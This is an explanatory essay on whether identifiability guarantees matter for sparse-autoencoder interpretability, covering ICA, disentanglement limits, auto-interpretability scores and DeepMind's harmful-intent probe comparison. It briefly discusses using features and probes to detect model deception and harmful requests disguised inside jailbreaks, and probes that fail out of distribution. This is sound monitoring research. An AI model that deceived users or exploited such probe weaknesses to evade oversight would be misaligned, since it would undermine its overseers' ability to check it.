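# Identifiability guarantees for interpretability methods: are they worth designing for?

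## What an identifiability guarantee is, and how dictionaries are judged without one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. One step in this work, which has taken much of their effort in recent years, is splitting these numbers into parts called features that each stand for something a person could name, such as a language, a place, or a tone of voice.

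An identifiability guarantee is a theorem that gives conditions under which the features a method finds are the only ones the data allow, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which they are listed. The sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for finding features, has no such theorem in its standard form. People who use it judge the features mainly by whether they make sense to a reader and help with some practical task. A guarantee usually requires stronger assumptions, a modified method or special data, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth having. The disagreement matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to use features as evidence about a model, for instance to find out whether it is deceiving its users.

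### Activations, atoms and sparse codes

A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers for each token, called an *activation*, where $n$ is often a few thousand.

Single entries, the network's neurons, are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this problem. Two hypotheses offer an explanation and a better unit of analysis, the direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a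 network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and the overlap is tolerable if few concepts are present at once.

Neither hypothesis is proven. In their favour, simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. But Barez and colleagues list concepts that are represented nonlinearly, and cite work in which neurons respond to unrelated concepts even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

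If the hypotheses hold, the natural thing to look for is a *dictionary*, a set of directions in activation space. Each direction is an *atom*. Write the $m$ atoms as the columns of a matrix $D$, with $m$ larger than $n$, and the aim is

$$x \approx Dz,$$

where $z$ is the *sparse code*, a list of $m$ coefficients that are nearly all zero. The few non-zero ones show which atoms, and how much of each, rebuild the activation.

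Because the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, the equation $x = Dz$ has more unknowns ($m$) than conditions ($n$), so if it has one solution it has infinitely many. Researchers use sparsity to choose among them. For a fixed dictionary, they can look for the code $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries whose reconstruction $Dz$ is closest to $x$. Finding this code exactly is intractable in general, and the classical approximate algorithms must run separately for each activation, which is too slow for the millions or billions of activations that a language model produces.

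A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) gets round this with a small neural network that learns to guess the code in one pass. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b'$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each coordinate of $z$ is a *latent*, and each latent goes with one atom, the matching column of $D$. For the middle layers of a language model a common choice is a dictionary with four to eight times as many atoms as the activation has entries. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the loss

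$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. It stands in for the number of non-zero coefficients, which would be the more direct thing to penalise but gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, nothing to follow.

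Rescaling an SAE illustrates the problem discussed in the rest of this section. If a researcher halves every coefficient of a trained SAE and doubles the length of every atom, the rebuilt activations stay the same, but the penalty falls by half with no gain in sparsity. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at one. A popular variant, the *TopK SAE*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

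### Why a low reconstruction error settles so little

Rescaling is only the mildest way to change a code without changing the reconstruction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, give the general form. Call the encoder $r$ and the decoder $q$. Take any invertible function $a$, use $a^{-1}$ to scramble the code, and build $a$ into the decoder to unscramble it:

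$$(q \circ a)\big(a^{-1}(r(x))\big) = q(r(x)).$$

The new pair is an autoencoder with different latents but the same reconstruction error on every activation. If one latent in the first version tracks speech and another tracks music, the corresponding two latents in the second may each track some blend of both. The error gives a researcher no reason to prefer one version and no sign that the other exists.

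The smallest example has two dimensions. Let two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, produce the activation $x = (s_1, s_2)$, so that the true atoms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Now turn both atoms by 45 degrees, which gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The same activation has coefficients

$$t_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

in the turned basis, and the reconstruction is exact in both. Whether anyone could tell from the data which pair of atoms is the true one depends on how the sources behave.

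Suppose both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotating the axes doesn't change that distance. So $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent Gaussian variables with the same mean and variance. A plot of the data is a round cloud with no preferred axes, however much data we collect. Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, which explains many measured quantities by a few hidden ones. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) writes the factor model as $x = Bz + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. For any rotation $P$, the matrix $BP$ and the factors $P^\top z$ give the same data with the same probability, so the data can't determine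 which of infinitely many candidates is $B$.

Now suppose the sources are sparse and usually only one is on at a time. The data contain points such as $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. In the original basis each point needs one atom, with coefficients 3 and 2 respectively. In the turned basis each needs both atoms, with coefficients of size 2.12 for the first point and 1.41 for the second. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the code has twice as many non-zero entries, and the sum of their sizes rises from 3 to 4.24 for the first point and from 2 to 2.83 for the second. Choosing the sparser code therefore recovers the right axes. The cloud is now a cross, and the only rotations and reflections that map a cross onto itself are those that swap its arms or flip their signs.

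That is the intuition behind SAEs, but it weakens once the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Suppose we add a third atom, $(0.71, 0.71)$, to the two true ones. An activation of $(2,2)$, where both sources are on, can then be coded with two coefficients of 2 or with a single coefficient of 2.83. The sparser code is wrong if the two sources are separate, but an SAE with a spare atom lowers its loss by giving the combination its own atom. For $(3,1)$, counting atoms does not help, because any two of the three atoms rebuild it exactly, which gives three codes of equal sparsity. Something like the first error occurs in trained SAEs. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with "S" that does not activate on the token "short", because a separate latent for that token has taken over part of the "S" latent's direction.

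### What further assumptions make possible

The two-dimensional example suggests that recovering the sources requires assuming something about them, and for some assumptions recovery has been proved possible. The best-known proof concerns independent component analysis. The older principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. This is independence only up to second order, and a round Gaussian cloud meets the condition however it is rotated. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, looked instead for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible in the full statistical sense. If the observed signals are a noise-free linear mixture of independent sources, and at most one source is Gaussian, this determines the mixing matrix up to the order and scale of its columns.

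The sparse sources show why it works. Suppose each is rarely on, independently of the other. Whenever exactly one is on, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are equal in size, so knowing one coefficient gives a good guess at the other. The turned coefficients are therefore not independent, even if they are uncorrelated, and a test of full independence rejects them.

There are two obstacles to applying this result to language models. The classical theorem covers no more sources than there are observed signals, whereas an SAE's dictionary has several times more atoms than dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the data came from a linear mixture. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that if the data did not, a decomposition into independent components may not exist, in which case the theorem does not apply.

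A second body of results, from sparse coding, allows more atoms than dimensions when the dictionary is known and only the code is unknown. A sufficiently sparse code is then unique if the dictionary is well conditioned, which roughly means that its atoms are distinct enough. Two measures of this are the mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, and the restricted isometry property, which concerns small groups of atoms rather than pairs. In the example with three atoms the coherence was 0.71, far higher than these results allow. When the dictionary is also unknown, other theorems guarantee a unique sparse factorisation under further conditions. It is doubtful how much of this applies to real networks. Barez and colleagues observe that high coherence is probably unavoidable in the activations of a large language model, where features are correlated.

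Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that essentially nothing can be recovered without such assumptions. They studied disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each underlying factor of the data (such as an object's colour or position) affects only one number. They showed that for any two or more independent factors $z$ whose joint density is the product of the separate ones, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

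The Gaussian example shows how to build such a function $f$. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value on a bell curve, rotates the result by 45 degrees, then runs the two conversions backwards. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a mixture of the old factors. Someone who sees only the data cannot know whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them, and a representation that is disentangled for one must be entangled for the other. This is consistent with Comon's result, which allows only linear mixtures, because the conversions to and from the bell curve are nonlinear. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the ambiguity remains even with infinite data.

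The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They conclude that assumptions are needed about both the method, so that it settles on a particular set of solutions, and the data, so that those solutions match the truth. An SAE meets the first requirement with its linear decoder and sparsity penalty. Whether a language model's activations meet the second is an empirical question, and nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

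They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors were known. The random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes a model's starting point) and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They also could not confirm that disentangled representations made later tasks easier to learn from few examples. The models were small and were not SAEs, so these results don't transfer directly. Still, the last finding gives some reason to doubt that the true factors, once found, must be the useful ones.

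### Two meanings of "identifiable"

A quantity is *identifiable* if the data, together with stated assumptions, fix it up to a named set of harmless changes. An *equivalence class* is the set of answers that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. In the Gaussian example, the class contains every rotation of the true atoms. In the sparse example, it contains only reorderings and sign flips, which do not affect interpretation. The class depends on what evidence is available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

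Nelson and colleagues distinguish two senses of "identifiability". In the older statistical sense, a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data. In econometrics, from a 1950 paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl onwards, the term means that one can recover the particular structure that generated the data. Adapted to neural networks, the first sense becomes *statistical identifiability*, or consistency, which means that independent training runs of a method give nearly the same answer, whether or not it is the true one. The second becomes *structural identifiability*, which means that the method recovers the true features that generated the data.

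Formally, let $f$ and $f'$ be the functions from input to representation that any two successful training runs produce. Success means reaching the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. The method is statistically identifiable, to within an error $\varepsilon$, if

$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \varepsilon$$

for some harmless change $h$, such as a reordering. If $u$ is the function that returns the true features, the method is structurally identifiable when every successful run satisfies

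$$\|h \circ f - u\| \le \varepsilon,$$

again for some harmless $h$, which may differ from run to run.

The second condition implies the first, with at most twice the error. If two runs each lie within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, up to reordering and sign flips, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other in the same sense, because reorderings and sign flips do not change distances. Consistency is therefore necessary for recovering the true features.

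Consistency across runs is not sufficient, because every run can make the same mistake. Nelson and colleagues use the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. If $y = x^2$ and the values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is $y = x - 1/6$. Everyone who repeats the fit with enough data gets this line, even though the true relationship is not linear. The same problem can occur with dictionaries. Principal component analysis returns the same perpendicular directions every time, so long as no two carry equal variance, but if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, those directions cannot be the full set of features. Similarly, an SAE that reliably merged two features that often occur together would be consistent but wrong.

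Consistency is still attractive because researchers can measure it without a list of true features, by training twice and comparing the results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt the statistical definition for that reason and call identifiability a "bare minimum" for uses such as steering or overseeing a model. However, both formal definitions describe runs that reach the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. Actual training stops at whatever solution gradient descent has found on a finite sample, so a theorem about the best solution does not by itself show that training will reach it.

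### Three standards for judging a dictionary

One way to judge a dictionary is to ask whether its method has a *recovery guarantee*, a theorem that the method finds the true features when its assumptions hold. A theorem that only promises agreement between runs is a weaker guarantee, for the reason just given. Joshi and colleagues argue that a guarantee is useful in practice because users know which assumption to check before they rely on the method, and what sort of failure to expect if the assumption is false. But the assumptions are about the true features, which nobody can observe. A proof that assumes $x = Dz$ does not cover concepts that a model represents nonlinearly, and the proof cannot show whether a model has any. A guarantee also does not ensure that the recovered features will be understandable to people or useful.

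Most SAE users first judge a dictionary by human legibility, checking whether the text on which a latent is active has a common theme. To do this for millions of latents, they have a language model describe each one and compute an *auto-interpretability score*, which measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active on new text. A high score is evidence that the description separates contexts in which the latent is active from those in which it is not. It is not evidence that the network uses the latent in its computation, or that the dictionary is unique, because two quite different dictionaries of the same activations could both be easy to read.

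A third group of researchers would set both questions aside and look at results on a *downstream task*, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues attribute the argument for this pragmatic approach to a 2025 essay by Nanda and others, who want researchers to pick test tasks on which success would mean progress towards the goal they care about. This standard is valuable because a method can fail it. Barez and colleagues report that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably carry over to downstream performance, which makes those measures poor guides by comparison.

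Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere, and identifiability is about ruling out such alternatives. They point to classifiers built on SAE latents that break down when the data change. The objection is fair, but it also applies to guarantees. A theorem gives no better reason to trust the method in a new situation if nobody has checked the theorem's assumptions there.

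How much the standards conflict depends on the use. A linear classifier gives a score $w^\top z$, and for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$w^\top z = (A^\top w)^\top (A^{-1} z),$$

so a remixed code supports exactly the same classifier with different weights. In the two-dimensional example, someone who wants to detect the first source can use the wrong atoms perfectly well, since $s_1 = (t_1 - t_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The person who goes wrong is the one who labels $t_1$ "the first source". Joshi and colleagues draw up the requirements along these lines. Classification needs the code only up to an invertible linear map (plus a shift), and steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour by changing its activations, may need only the group of dimensions that belongs to a concept. Editing a particular piece of a model's knowledge needs the individual elements. They offer this as a proposal, and leave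 open which of the weaker forms are enough in practice.

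## Judging a dictionary by whether people can read it

At first, researchers read the passages that most activated a latent and looked for the common theme themselves. Language models now do most of this work, because an SAE often has tens of thousands of latents.

### From top examples to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out a typical version of the procedure:

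1. They draw 200 latents at random from the dictionary, leaving out "dead" ones that are active on fewer than one token in a million.
2. For each latent, they collect up to 15 passages on which it is most strongly active.
3. They give these passages to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which writes a short description such as "sentiment terms".
4. They assemble 100 test passages for the latent. It is active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50.
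5. A separate GPT-4o-mini model predicts from the description alone which test passages activate the latent.
6. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the dictionary's score is the average over the 200 latents.

Guessing earns 0.5, because half of the test passages activate the latent.

Other versions change the question in step 5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model predicts how active the latent will be, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. This takes a lot of compute. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens that activate the latent and some that do not,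 and the model uses the description to judge which marks are correct.

All of these scores depend on the quality of the written description as well as the readability of the latent. Heap and colleagues give an example of a latent whose three most strongly activating passages all contain the token "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The language model's description begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A person would quickly spot the shared letters, so a low score would reflect a poor description of a readable latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, criticises the standard method on these grounds, proposes scores that skip the written description, and compares them with human judgements.

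### Readable latents in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score depends on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs (with $k = 32$) on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
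- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector;
- the model as it stood at initialisation, before any training;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama-3.1-70B write the descriptions and make the predictions, and used fuzzing as their main score. They report it as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

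On the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, and only the control fell to about chance. The paper presents the scores in charts, so the figures here come from Papernotes' summary under the same title, which appears to be machine-written and may be unreliable. It gives 0.79 for the trained Pythia-6.9b, 0.87 to 0.88 for the randomised versions and 0.50 for the control. If those figures are right, anyone choosing the SAE with the highest score would have picked one trained on a randomised network. In the smallest models the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew.

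The control suggests why this happens. A network with random weights still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so the word "tasks" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. An SAE can learn a latent for that pattern, and the latent is easy to describe and its description easy to check. In the control, each occurrence of "tasks" gets a new random vector, so there is no stable pattern to find. Heap and colleagues' examples from the randomised networks fit this account, with one latent responding to "tasks", another to "small" and another to "papers".

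They then measured how far each latent depends on particular tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Latents that combined high entropy with an accurate description, meaning that they tracked a theme across many different words, turned up only in the trained network.

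So the trained SAEs did contain something extra that the average score missed. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise, and they tested one family of models with one describing model. But their result weakens the common inference from a high score to a claim about what the network has learned. To support that claim, we need a comparison with a network that has learned nothing, or a measure, like the entropy, that separates trained networks from untrained ones. This matters for safety work because a latent with the description "deception" and an excellent score could just be responding to the word "lie".

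In a different control, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They gave each atom a random direction and let training move it no further than a cosine similarity of 0.8 from where it began. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the restricted SAE scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the unrestricted one. This is less damning than it sounds, because the restricted atoms still had plenty of room to learn. An atom at the limit has moved 37 degrees, which in a space of thousands of dimensions is enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction. A harsher version fixed the encoder at random, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. Roughly 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. So readability does suffer when latents cannot adapt to the data, although a fair number of random ones still pass.

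### The latents that an average hides

Both of these studies sampled latents uniformly, so a latent active on one token in five counted the same as one active on one in a million. In a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this can make a dictionary look far more readable than it is. They wrote the post after a disappointing test of SAEs on harmful requests, which the next section describes.

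Their extreme case is an SAE with $M$ latents on activations with $N$ entries. Of these latents, $M - N$ each respond to one specific pair of adjacent words, and the remaining $N$ do all the work of rebuilding the activation. To put illustrative numbers on it, let $N$ be 2,000 and $M$ be 64,000. Suppose that each word-pair latent scores a perfect 1 and each of the others scores 0.5, which is chance. The uniform average is

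$$\frac{62{,}000 \times 1 + 2{,}000 \times 0.5}{64{,}000} \approx 0.98.$$

Yet somebody who feeds the model a sentence and looks at the active latents will see almost nothing but unreadable ones.

The remedy is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by $f_i$, the fraction of tokens on which it is active:

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

If each word-pair latent is active on one token in 100,000 and the other 2,000 latents are active on every token, the weighted average is 0.50. This average measures how readable a typical active latent will be, which is what a user of the dictionary wants to know.

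Real SAEs cannot be this bad, because the sparsity penalty prevents 2,000 latents from being active at once. But the penalty controls only the average number of active latents per token. Two latents each active on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 19.9% and another on 0.1%, so training does little to discourage very frequent latents if they help with reconstruction. Smith and colleagues report that such latents appear in TopK SAEs and in JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, and that they often seem uninterpretable.

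They compared several kinds of SAE, each with about 131,000 latents, on Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but on the weighted averages nearly all the SAEs became less readable as the number of active latents per token rose. Within each SAE, the frequent latents tended to score worse than the rare ones. The researchers also added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. This removed most of the latents that were active on more than about a tenth of tokens. Reconstruction got slightly worse, but the weighted score tended to improve.

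They are unsure whether this made the SAE better. The penalty might have split each frequent, unreadable latent into several rarer ones that are equally unreadable. Or the frequent latents might be real directions in the network that nobody has yet learned to interpret. In that case, removing them makes the dictionary easier to read but less accurate. No legibility score, weighted or not, can distinguish these possibilities.

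### Whether readable dictionaries work better

These gaps would matter less if readable dictionaries were also the useful ones. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering, where they added a multiple of one atom to the activation to bring out that atom's concept. They trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

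Each SAE received two scores. The first was the auto-interpretability score described above. For the second, the researchers took 100 latents with their descriptions and used each latent's atom to steer the model while it answered ordinary instructions. They tried six steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and evaluated it on another five. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

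Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which checks, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more readable one also steers better. A value of 1 means that this always holds, 0 means that agreements and disagreements balance, and $-1$ means that it never holds. Over all 4,005 pairs the value was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

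The overall figure hides a lot of variation. $\tau_b$ was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, and $-0.22$ among those with about 520, although each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be chance. The study also probably overstates slightly how well legibility predicts steering. The judge rates whether the output expresses the concept in the latent's description, so a latent with a wrong description will tend to fail the steering test even if its atom has a strong and consistent effect.

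Wang and colleagues suspected that latents which barely affect the output were obscuring the comparison, so they ranked latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token and kept those with large effects. Steering scores were on average 52.52% higher than with the best existing selection method, and an SAE's readability score no longer correlated with how well its selected latents steered. The study compares whole SAEs, and only on steering, so it doesn't show whether readability helps with tasks in which a person has to understand the latent, such as forming a hypothesis about why a model misbehaved.

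### Why a theorem cannot supply the meaning

Although legibility is weak evidence, an identifiability guarantee does not replace it, because a set of factors can be unique and still mean nothing to a person. The conditions in Comon's theorem, for instance, concern how the sources are distributed and combined, not whether anyone could name them.

Moran and Aragam describe an old fix for the rotation problem in factor analysis that illustrates the gap. The analyst requires the matrix $B$ in $x = Bz + \varepsilon$ to be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries. The first measurement then depends only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. No rotation except the identity preserves this pattern, so the factors are unique. The drawback, as Moran and Aragam point out, is that the factors are now tied to whichever measurements are listed first.

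A small example shows how much this can matter. Take two independent Gaussian sources with variance one, and two noise-free measurements, $s_1$ and $s_1 + s_2$. If we list them in that order, the triangular rule gives $z_1 = s_1$ and $z_2 = s_2$, which are the true sources. If we list them the other way round, it gives

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

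and each factor is a blend of the two sources. Both answers are unique under the rule, and the data fit both perfectly. The entries of an activation have no natural order either, so a dictionary that owed its uniqueness to such a rule would be reproducible and arbitrary at once.

A stronger guarantee, that the method recovers the true features, does not close the gap. Heap and colleagues note that if inputs have the form $x = Dz + \varepsilon$ with a sparse code $z$, then multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives

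$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same form with the same code. A layer of random weights can therefore pass on the sparse structure of its input. A method with a recovery guarantee could succeed on such a network, and what it recovered would be features of the text that the network had never learned to use. The guarantee would be sound, and it would fail Heap and colleagues' control just as the legibility score did.

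The true features of a trained network may also be unfamiliar to people. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post imagines a model with its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. Perfect recovery would return the model's concept, which is arguably what an interpretability researcher should want. But a person would have to study where the two concepts differ before relying on the recovered feature, and an identifiability theorem would not help with that.

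Some identifying assumptions make factors easier to name. Moran and Aragam describe *anchor features*, observed variables that depend on only one factor. If every factor has at least two anchors, the loadings are identifiable under some additional conditions, and a reader can name each factor after its anchors. In a topic model, an anchor would be a word that occurs in only one topic. In a language model, the observed variables are neurons, which tend to mix concepts, so anchors are much less likely to exist and would be harder to interpret if they did. A researcher with a provably unique dictionary of activations would still have to read the top-activating examples to find out what its latents represent.

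## Judging a dictionary by usefulness: DeepMind's test on harmful requests

A researcher can read a latent's top examples to learn what it seems to mean, but this doesn't show whether knowing the meaning is useful. Smith and colleagues tried to test usefulness in an experiment they reported in March 2025. They had put a lot of work into SAEs, and reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was hard to do before. So they compared SAEs with a simple alternative on a practical task, spotting users who ask a model for something harmful.

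The alternative was a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it can put weight on every entry of the activation, so it has thousands of ways to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE latents, to be less prone to this. If latents match the concepts the model uses, a handful of them should capture harmful intent without the accidental differences. The sparse probe should then perform better *out of distribution*, meaning on data that differ systematically from its training data.

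### The harmful-intent test

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They labeled each request by what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the model would have complied.

The team changed both the sources and the style of the prompts for the out-of-distribution set. The new sources included a collection of harmless requests that look harmful enough for models to refuse them by mistake. In both sets, the team had put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's refusals, and had turned others into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. Training used four jailbreaks and two innocent tasks, and the out-of-distribution set used two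 new jailbreaks and two new tasks. A probe therefore had to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks and ignore alarming words when the user wanted nothing harmful. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent of the original SAE could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, a sparse probe fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. The gap was not huge, and five latents were enough to close most of it.

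The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary text instead of real conversations. They came from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google had published. The team tried training new SAEs and fine-tuning the old ones on conversations. Both approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe.

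Another experiment suggests where the rest of the gap comes from. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the original ones. This lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on new examples from the training distribution, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly out of distribution.

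The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless Alpaca prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, which also helped the dense probe, since it would presumably have learned them too. The final numbers therefore understate what the SAEs contributed, although the team thought it might have found the flaws without them, given more time.

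The dense probe's near-perfect score also needs careful interpretation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes for harmful requests on seven open models, and the probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. On two collections of harmful requests they had not seen, the probes identified only 0% to 43% of the requests as harmful. When the researchers kept the phrasing of some harmful requests but replaced the harmful content with something innocent, the probes still called most of the altered requests harmful, which suggests that they had learned how such requests are worded.

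These results are compatible with Smith and colleagues'. DeepMind trained its probe on harmful requests disguised in several ways and on innocent tasks containing alarming words, so phrasing was a poor guide to harm. It also used a more lenient measure, AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples, while accuracy depends on where the probe draws the line. Still, the results suggest that the success of dense probes depends on the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes usefully complement other classifiers in detecting misuse for cyberattacks, but it still lists robustness to changes in the data as a difficult problem for them.

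### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit dense probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their study is not fully independent of DeepMind's test, because two of the study's five authors worked on both.

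It used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them. They compared this with five methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

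If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test score, they will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a design they call a "quiver of arrows", in which a practitioner chooses whichever of several methods does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They compared the test score of a practitioner who had only the five ordinary methods with the score of one who also had SAE probes. If SAE probes add anything, the second practitioner should do better.

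With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. This was expected, because a dense probe already works well with enough data. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and making one class as rare as one example in 20. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. The same was true when they flipped up to half of the training labels and compared logistic regression directly with an SAE probe.

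The researchers tested changes in the data on eight tasks, for instance by training on English sentences and testing on French ones, and the ordinary probe again did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. So the latent tracked something closer to the concept in some languages than to the general concept its description implied.

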